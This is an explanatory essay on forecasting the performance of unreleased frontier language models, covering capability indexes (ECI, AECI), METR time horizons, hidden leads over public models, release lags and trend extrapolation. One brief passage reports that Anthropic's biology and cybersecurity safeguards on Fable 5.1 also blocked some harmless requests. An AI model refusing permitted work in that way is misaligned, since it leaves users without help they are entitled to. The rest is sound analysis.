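# Predicting the performance of unreleased frontier language models when the best models are not public

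## What the forecaster is predicting and what is hidden

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. A few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each tests and uses a new model internally before selling access to it. When someone forecasts how the next release will perform, the developer may therefore already have some of the results, which the forecaster cannot see.

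Suppose an outsider in December 2026 wants to predict how the next flagship model will score. The newest public Anthropic model is Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists work the model had done before its release, including software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have managed. A forecaster extrapolating from public models in October was therefore starting from models that Anthropic had already surpassed internally.

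### Where a model's performance comes from

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical document released with those models in September, describes this text as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks.

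Further training turns the base model into a product, and much of the recent gain in ability comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way. Models have improved less at tasks that require judgment. When the evaluation group METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who expects a large gain from reinforcement learning should expect much more of it on benchmarks with checkable answers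 than on those that test judgment.

The third source is reasoning at the time of use. Before it answers, a model can write out intermediate steps, including approaches it tries and then abandons. More reasoning uses more computation and usually raises the score on hard problems, so the same weights can get different scores depending on how much computation the user allows.

### The scales

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is

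loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the model gave the right token a probability of one half on (geometric) average. Researchers also report the quantity as log-perplexity. Two losses are comparable only on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way, and neither one includes anything that reinforcement learning or longer reasoning adds afterwards.

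A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share of problems solved. Scores are easy to read but soon become less useful, because once models solve nearly every problem, a better model can't score much higher. Replacement benchmarks are expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

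The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model *m* has a capability C, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty solves half the problems. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, three units above 95%: equal steps in capability show up as smaller and smaller steps in the score. A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results at once (1,324 of them in the original paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks). Two models can share a scale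 without ever having taken the same test, provided that other models link the tests they took.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch's published version puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. A single number also hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their estimated capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

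Anthropic maintains its own variant of the ECI, the AECI, and much of what outsiders know about its unreleased models is reported in AECI points. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarizes the method, the variant covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI points are not interchangeable, though the similar names make them easy to confuse. One day after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company revised the wording to distinguish its "internal fork" from the public leaderboard.

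The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading that it is how long a model can work alone. The horizon also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

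Horizon estimates are imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings and found that a systematic error in them, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed. Horizons also give a rough idea of how much reasoning at the time of use helps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that this OpenAI model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without a written chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5, an older and weaker model, reached two hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks with reasoning allowed. The two task sets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

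### What outsiders can know about a model

Some models are unknown outside their developer. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Developers also save snapshots of a model during training, so the best hidden model may be an unfinished version that will keep improving for weeks.

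A developer may disclose a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with the system it calls Model 2. Outsiders then have only the description and perhaps a few scores that the developer chooses to share, and they cannot test the model themselves.

Other models are open only to selected users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but limited access to a closed group of partners because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Trackers disagree about how to classify such a model. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart of public models in May, while Epoch's list of ECI scores omits it. The public frontier is the best score reached by any model that outsiders can use at a given date. The stricter rule is easier to apply,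 and it adds a model to this frontier only when anyone can sign up for it. Until then the model counts as hidden, though less hidden than the others.

Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a model before its release. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and received Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks. Its summary is dated September 1, the day of the release, so the public learned nothing from it in advance.

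The last group is the fully public models, and even these can be partly hidden. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on the previous version, Fable 5.1, would also block some harmless requests. An outsider who tests Fable in those fields measures the safeguards along with the model.

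### The forecast as a sum

A forecaster can write the next model's score as

new score = public frontier + hidden lead + further gain.

The hidden lead is the gap between the public frontier and the best unreleased model. The further gain is what the developer adds or gives up between that model and the one it sells. All three terms have to be on the same scale.

Even the public frontier is hard to measure precisely. In Epoch's data of September 1, 2026, the top model was Claude Fable 5, released in June, which scored 162.5 points with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. The score is also out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the model twice. Scores are least reliable at the top of the scale, where few models have yet done well on the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspected that this made their method overestimate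 the difficulty of those benchmarks.

Estimates of the hidden lead depend on what developers choose to reveal. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw scores for unreleased models, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evidence that is disclosed is often in AECI points. Converting the lead to months depends on the release lag, the time between a model's existence inside the developer and its public release, which forecasters mostly have to infer as well. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and came out on September 1, which suggests that the finished model was at most about three months old at release.

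The further gain depends on how long the developer keeps working and how fast it makes progress. Three more months would add 3.5 points at 14 points a year, or 7 points at twice that pace. The pace is uncertain, partly because the best evidence on it is also hidden. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that argument hard to defend.

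It is easy to count the same progress in both the hidden lead and the further gain. Suppose that models improve at a steady 14 points a year and that every one of them waits three months for release. The hidden lead is then 3.5 points, and the model that comes out three months from now is the one that already exists, so the further gain is zero. A forecaster who takes the 3.5-point lead and then adds three months of the public trend arrives at 7 points, twice the true rise. A single technique can cause the same error. If a developer announces a better pretraining method in November, it looks like a further gain, but the hidden model may have used that method since August, in which case the lead already contains it. (Whether two techniques that really are distinct deliver their full gains together is a separate dispute.)

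One objection to adding points comes from *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The ECI gets its even spacing from the assumed S-shaped curve, so the objection applies to it too. The objection matters little to someone who only wants to predict the published index number, because a later release will show whether the prediction was right. It matters more to anyone who reads a 7-point rise as twice the improvement of a 3.5-point rise.

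### Three targets

The sum can serve for three different predictions, and people often answer one with an estimate that belongs to another.

The performance of the best model in existence today equals that of the public frontier plus the hidden lead, with no further gain. This is the relevant figure for what a developer can do internally, but it is the hardest to check because the model may never be released.

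The best model released by a given date is publicly known, and it depends on the releases of several companies. Thirteen models set or raised the ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, ten of them from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. To predict the record for a future date, a forecaster needs to know how far ahead each company's unreleased models are and how willing the company is to release them, because a model that is held back doesn't count toward the record, however strong it is.

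Predicting the score of a named product is different again, because a new flagship may not beat the public frontier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 on the ECI, against 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March. A forecast that added any positive amount to the public frontier for Anthropic's hidden lead would have been at least 2.6 points too high. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also scored slightly below Fable 5. The forecaster must also specify the exact variant, because GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, plain GPT-5.5 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant 143.6. That 18-point spread is equivalent to more than a year of progress at the frontier.

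## Estimating how far the best hidden model is ahead

The most direct evidence of the hidden lead is the scores that developers sometimes publish for unreleased models. Outsiders can also consider how long developers held earlier models before release, what employees tell reporters, and results that developers publicize, such as a mathematical proof. To estimate the lead in points, forecasters have to convert this other evidence, and for some of it no conversion exists.

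### Model 2 on two scales

Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report assessing whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In the August 2026 edition, it described two internal models as they stood on July 15. Model 1 was about as capable as Mythos 5, released in June, and Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Press accounts give AECI scores of 162.79 for Model 2 and 161.29 for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz equates that 1.5-point difference to only about a month of progress (*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi).

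Model 2 looks much further ahead on CoBench, a test that Anthropic built from its own engineering problems. Anthropic gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found, which is not in the snapshot. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2's score is a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to that threshold.

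The CoBench lead is hard to convert into months because scores do not rise steadily with time. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so the lead is 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 and only 8 over Mythos Preview.

A general index dilutes a specialized gain. If a model improves by the equivalent of 15 points on a tenth of the benchmarks and not at all on the others, its average rises by 1.5 points. The AECI is not a plain average, but the effect is similar. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left general skills out of Model 2 because it wanted the model for internal work. Axios reports that the company uses it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks that a model carries out over many steps.

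Saturated tests could produce the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledged in the Risk Report that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register improvements. If many of the benchmarks behind the AECI are also saturated, a better model can score only slightly higher on the index, while it can still improve substantially on CoBench. In that case, the true general lead was larger than 1.5 points and should appear once someone adds harder benchmarks. If Model 2 is instead a specialist, a general product released later may not share its advantage.

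A hidden model's lead can vary by task, as Mythos 5.1 shows. Before its release, it scored 161.98 on AECI, 1.25 points above Opus 5, the best Claude model then available, but it scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench. Anthropic suspects this was because it ran shorter investigations, and the company's staff had the impression that it was somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for the kind of work CoBench covers. METR tested it before release and found it markedly better than Opus 5 at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. METR still rated it below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. A hidden lead of about one AECI point therefore doesn't reliably predict the lead on any particular benchmark, and the hidden model may even score lower than the public one.

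Anthropic's description of Model 2 puts only an upper limit on the size of the improvement. The company wrote that the step up was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so it could be any size below that, and the AECI score suggests it was small. The earlier step was worth several releases, but it doesn't follow that Model 2 is also multiple releases ahead for internal purposes, as thezvi presumes.

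The AECI lead is uncertain. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00 by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Model 2's lead is about a seventh of the width of that interval. When two models are scored on the same benchmarks, some of the error cancels in the difference between their scores. But the September scores are based on 46 results for Mythos 5.1 and 97 for Mythos 5, so the overlap is limited.

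Anthropic also refits the whole index whenever it adds models, which changes old scores. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 in the August figures and 159.46 on September 1. This 1.8-point drop is larger than Model 2's lead, so a forecaster should only subtract scores from the same fit.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it confirmed that this was neither Model 1 nor Model 2. Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 on the general index in the September fit. Model 2, which Anthropic had called exploratory, was 1.5 points above Mythos 5 in the August fit. As far as the two fits can be compared, Anthropic released a model that beat Model 2 on this index seven weeks after the Risk Report's cutoff date, and a forecast that used Model 2's score for the next release would have been about a point too low.

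### From points to months

To convert a lead into time, divide it by the rate of progress:

lead in months = 12 × lead in points ÷ points gained per year.

Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. At that rate, Model 2's 1.5-point lead equals 1.3 months of progress. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That raises the rate to about 26 points a year and shortens the lead to three weeks. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8 times, puts the lead between two and four weeks.

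Anthropic's own recent rate of progress is the right one for estimating how long ago its internal models passed the level of Mythos 5. Estimating when the public will have a model as good as Model 2 requires the public frontier's rate, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also advance that frontier.

We can also convert an AECI lead to public ECI points by expressing it in months, if a month brings equivalent progress on both indexes. Model 2's lead of 1.5 AECI points is 1.3 months, which is worth 1.5 ECI points at the public trend of 14 points a year. The two point values match only because the older AECI slope happens to be close to the public one. With the faster AECI rate and the same public trend, the lead shrinks to 0.8 ECI points.

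### METR's chart of later models

METR's November assessment includes Anthropic models newer than Model 2. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article about the assessment, the appendix lists four unreleased models, one of which dates from 2022. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 has an AECI score of 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, which was already public, and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, so the hidden lead was 4.1 points in early November.

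These scores clearly come from a different fit than the September scores. In September Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, and its new score of 172.5 is above the top of the interval Anthropic gave then. Subtracting Mythos 5's September score from Model 4's November score would give a lead of 19 points, but more than half of that would come from the change of scale.

The size of a point may have changed as well. Anthropic fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If METR's chart does the same, Mythos 5.1's lead over that model has grown from 32 points to 42.5, so the scale has stretched by about a third. Model 4's lead of 4.1 points would then be 3.1 points on the September scale. That is 2.7 months of progress at the old rate, or about six weeks at 1.9 times that rate. This assumes the scale stretched evenly, which is doubtful near the top. Still, the adjusted lead is about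 twice the one Model 2 had in July.

Much of this lead may have disappeared within days of METR's publication on November 5, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. If Model 4 was a version of what Anthropic released, the public frontier caught up with it that week. Otherwise, some of the lead may still be hidden. The hidden lead is largest just before a release and smallest just after, so an estimate of it is of little use without a date.

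The trend lines on the chart are more contentious than the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier growth ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and at the low end growth would barely have accelerated. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is an artifact. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

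Two months earlier, Anthropic had interpreted its scores differently. Its September system card argued that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line, after which progress continued at its earlier pace. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old line. From Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.1 on September 1, scores rose by 2.5 points, or 10 to 15 points a year, which is about the old rate. Anthropic also attributed Mythos Preview's gains to factors other than AI speeding up its research. If a one-off factor such as a much larger model was responsible, there is no reason to expect the same jump every few months.

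A jump and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart in a short series, because a line drawn across a jump rises more steeply than the points on either side do. The later models could help tell which one happened. Model 4 is 6.1 points above Mythos 5.1 on METR's chart, or about 4.6 on the September scale if the stretching was even, which is four months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic finished the two models between two weeks and nearly five months apart, judging by the June knowledge cutoff of Mythos 5.1, METR's access to it in August and the months given for Model 4. Progress has sped up a great deal if the gap was six weeks, but these two models are no evidence of a speed-up if it was more than four months.

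Besides the chart, METR drew on about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR limits its conclusion that the pace doubled to capabilities on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. A forecaster who relies on such summaries could easily apply the doubling to tasks that require judgment, which METR's conclusion does not cover.

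Outside reviewers can also reveal how a developer's public statements differ from its private estimates. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a developer reports that a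 quantity is below some threshold, outsiders should allow that it may be only just below.

### How long models have waited for release

Most hidden models have no score, so the forecaster has to start from the release lag. Recorded lags vary widely, partly because people measure them from different starting points.

| Model | Start of the clock | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
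| o1 | First press reports of the research behind it, November 2023 | September 2024, as a preview | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class | First internal use of Mythos Preview, February 24, 2026 | June 2026 | 14 to 18 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Between the June 2026 knowledge cutoff and METR's testing in August | September 1, 2026 | 2 weeks to 3 months |

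The two OpenAI lags are the longest, but they overstate how far ahead a finished product was. When OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the base model still needed further training and testing before anyone could use it as an assistant. The lag for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, is measured from an even earlier stage, an experimental result. OpenAI spent part of those ten months building the model it released.

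The lead time for Mythos Preview starts on February 24, when ordinary Anthropic staff could use an early version. The model existed somewhat earlier, because Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, before allowing widespread internal use. A group of partners got access six weeks after February 24. Everyone else got a model of that class in June, under a different name and after further training.

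Safeguards account for much of that second wait. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking skills and said it would develop protections for later models. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. A developer can finish a model without knowing when it will be safe to sell. The lag for a model with new dangerous abilities will probably be longer than the two weeks to three months for Fable 5.1, which was a modest step up from models that already had safeguards.

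A lag converts into points at the developer's own rate of progress. If a company halves its release lag while doubling its pace, its hidden lead in points stays the same, so faster releases are not in themselves a sign that the public is catching up. (A changing lag also distorts any trend drawn through release dates.)

### Competition and the accounts of insiders

One argument for a small hidden lead is that customers can't pay for a model they can't use, and a company that holds back its best work for long risks losing them to a rival. Anthropic's recent schedule fits this argument. It released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between June and early November 2026. Releasing a new model every month or so leaves little time for a large lead to build up, unless the company is withholding its strongest models.

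*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and are struggling to make them safe enough to release. The Axios article appeared on November 24, two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, and draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the models can be made safe enough. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

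So many sources at two competing companies are hard to dismiss, and some of them have presumably used the models. But "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and the article gives no benchmark score for these models. Alarmed insiders also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are not alarmed. Insiders have overestimated the effect of a new model before. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and METR suspected that even the staff's estimates of their own productivity were too high.

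An earlier case gives a rough idea of what such language can mean. Anthropic called the benchmark results of Mythos Preview "a striking leap", and the model was 5.8 AECI points above the previous trend, or five months of progress at the old rate. If the sources in November had something similar in mind, the hidden lead was about twice what Model 4's score suggests. This is a guess about how people use words, but it shows that the article could be accurate without a lead of years.

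The commercial argument is also weaker than it first appears. A company can profit from a model it never sells by using it to write code and generate training data for the next model, as Anthropic does with Model 2. If the leading companies hold back for the same reason, neither loses customers to the other. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. A spokesperson told Mills that safety requirements OpenAI has since adopted could slow its releases further. Competition pushes companies to release products, but it doesn't limit how good an unreleased model can be.

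The disclosed scores and the recent lags suggest a hidden lead of between a few weeks and about four months. The insiders' accounts are a good reason to raise the upper end of that range, perhaps to half a year or more, when estimating how good the best existing model is, but they are much less relevant to the next public release. If a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to sell, the lead can keep growing while customers get a weaker model, as they did with Opus 4.7. Caution can also slow the hidden models. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more work on security.

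### What the mathematical proofs reveal

Mills also points to results that anyone can inspect. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. OpenAI's published chart of pretraining loss also includes an unreleased model, though this is less striking than the proof of a famous theorem.

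A proof establishes that a model, together with whatever computing power and human help it had, could solve the problem at least once. A benchmark score usually measures something else, namely how often a model succeeds within a fixed budget. The number of attempts makes a large difference here. If a model has a probability *p* of finding a proof in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finding at least one in *n* attempts is

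1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. A model a tenth as likely to succeed on each attempt would have a 39% chance with 5,000 attempts and a 99% chance with 50,000. A developer with a large enough budget could therefore get the proof from either model. An outsider who doesn't know how many attempts the developer made, and how much computation went into each, can't tell how much of the achievement to credit to a better model.

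Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof. A thousand failed attempts do no harm if the checker reliably picks out the one that works. Someone who asks a model for legal advice or a research plan has no such checker and usually gets one answer. An impressive proof may therefore be weak evidence of how well the eventual product will do on tasks that call for judgment.

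Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tries a model on 1,000 open problems and solves 20. The public sees the 20 proofs but not the 980 failures. A second company with a better model might try 40 problems, solve 10, and look half as successful. Hundreds of proofs are stronger evidence than one, because luck on a single problem can't explain them, but readers can't calculate the success rate unless the developer also reports how many problems it tried.

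Even so, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should raise a forecaster's estimate of the hidden lead. The problem is so famous that many people must have tried public models on it, some at considerable expense, and none had produced a proof. That suggests that the hidden model is more capable, or that it was run on a budget no outsider could match. Running the best public model on similar unsolved problems, with the same budget and human help, would show which.

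## Extrapolating from the models the public can test

A forecaster can also ignore the hidden models and extend the trend in public scores. Every public model was hidden until its release, so past release dates already include the usual delay between development and release. As long as that delay stays the same, the forecaster doesn't need to know how long it is.

### A line through the record-setters

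The simplest method is to take the models that beat all earlier ones on an index when they came out, fit a straight line to their scores by release date using least squares, and extend it to a future date. Epoch AI did this with the 13 models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year and fits closely. The models are less than a point from it on average, and the farthest, GPT-5 Pro, is about two points below.

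To get a margin of error, Epoch refitted the line on 500 resampled versions of the index and allowed for the scatter of individual models around it. The forecast for November 5, 2026 is 167.7, with a 90% interval from 164.2 to 173.7. The interval applies only to the next model that sets a record, and it assumes that the trend stays straight.

Leaving out models that did not set a record keeps small, cheap releases from lowering the trend line. It also favors lucky scores, because a model whose measured score is too high is more likely to count as a record.

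### From release date to a benchmark score

An index forecast doesn't say how the next model will do on a particular benchmark. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict that. The one-step version fits an S-shaped curve directly to the release date:

score = σ(a × date + b).

The two-step version first predicts a general measure of ability and then converts it to a score:

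ability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × ability + f).

Here σ is the logistic function, and a to f are numbers fitted to past models. The first step uses only frontier models. The second step uses all the models, which gives the S-curve many more data points, and assumes that models of equal ability earn the same score whether or not they were at the frontier when they were released.

They tried two measures of ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other was the first principal component, or PC-1, a weighted average of benchmark scores with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They also tried replacing the release date with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

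For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. Starting with the second group, they used each method to predict each later group from all the groups before it. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Intermediate measure | Error when predicting from release date | Error when predicting from training compute |
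|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

With an intermediate measure, release date predicted performance better than compute did. Release date reflects both larger training runs and better methods, while compute reflects only the first. This helps outsiders, because developers now rarely publish their compute. But the ranking is uncertain, since few of the 38 models were at the frontier and the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be chance.

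Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% for models in a simple scaffold and 87% for models in the best scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they forecast 0.73 on a scale they expected to top out at 1.67.

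The 87% forecast was somewhat too high. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best SWE-bench score at 75% in August 2025, and in November Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. If nobody did better in the next few weeks, the forecast missed by about six points, less than the method's typical error in the backtest. The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low, because the method ignores gains from longer reasoning. Checking the 54% forecast fairly would require running the same simple scaffold on the models available in January 2026.

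The scaffold can matter more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. That difference is about three times the typical backtest error, so a forecast for an unreleased model should specify both the scaffold and the benchmark.

### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law relates performance to compute within one family of models, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. Pooling families doesn't work well, because some get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that all families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. For a model *m* in family *f*,

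S_m ≈ θ_f × log C_m + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α.

S is a short list of abilities, C is training compute, E is the error rate on the benchmark of interest, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function. θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all of them.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" calculated the principal components of standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Using these components, the paper could predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

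The second equation doesn't involve compute, so it works for models whose developers keep compute secret. But it requires benchmark scores for the model itself, so it can't predict when a better model will appear. It is more useful when a developer discloses a few scores for a model that outsiders can't test, because a forecaster can use them to estimate the rest. These estimates can be wrong, however. Model 2 scored barely above Mythos 5 on AECI, and a forecaster who had only that score would have missed most of Model 2's large lead on CoBench.

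### When secrecy does no harm

Let H(t) be the score of the best hidden model at time t, and suppose that every model waits for a time L before release. The public frontier is then

P(t) = H(t − L).

If hidden models improve along a straight line, H(t) = a + bt, the public frontier is

P(t) = (a − bL) + bt.

The public line has the same slope as the hidden one and sits lower by bL. Fitting a line to public scores estimates the intercept a − bL as a single number, so the extrapolation is correct even if a and L are not known separately. The same holds if hidden progress follows a curve, since the public curve has the same shape, shifted by L. The forecaster still has to choose the right kind of curve, but that would be true even if every model were public.

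The public data contain no information about the lag L. If hidden scores rise by 14 points a year, a one-month lag means a hidden lead of 1.2 points, and a one-year lag means a lead of 14 points. Either lag could produce the same series of public scores. Extrapolation can therefore predict the next release, but not how good the best existing model is.

The forecast goes wrong when the lag changes. If it goes from L₀ to L₁, the public frontier shifts off the old line by

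b × (L₀ − L₁).

At 14 points a year, a three-month change in the lag moves the next release 3.5 points from the forecast, above it if the lag shortens and below it if the lag lengthens. The public frontier then rises at the same rate as before, so the error doesn't grow.

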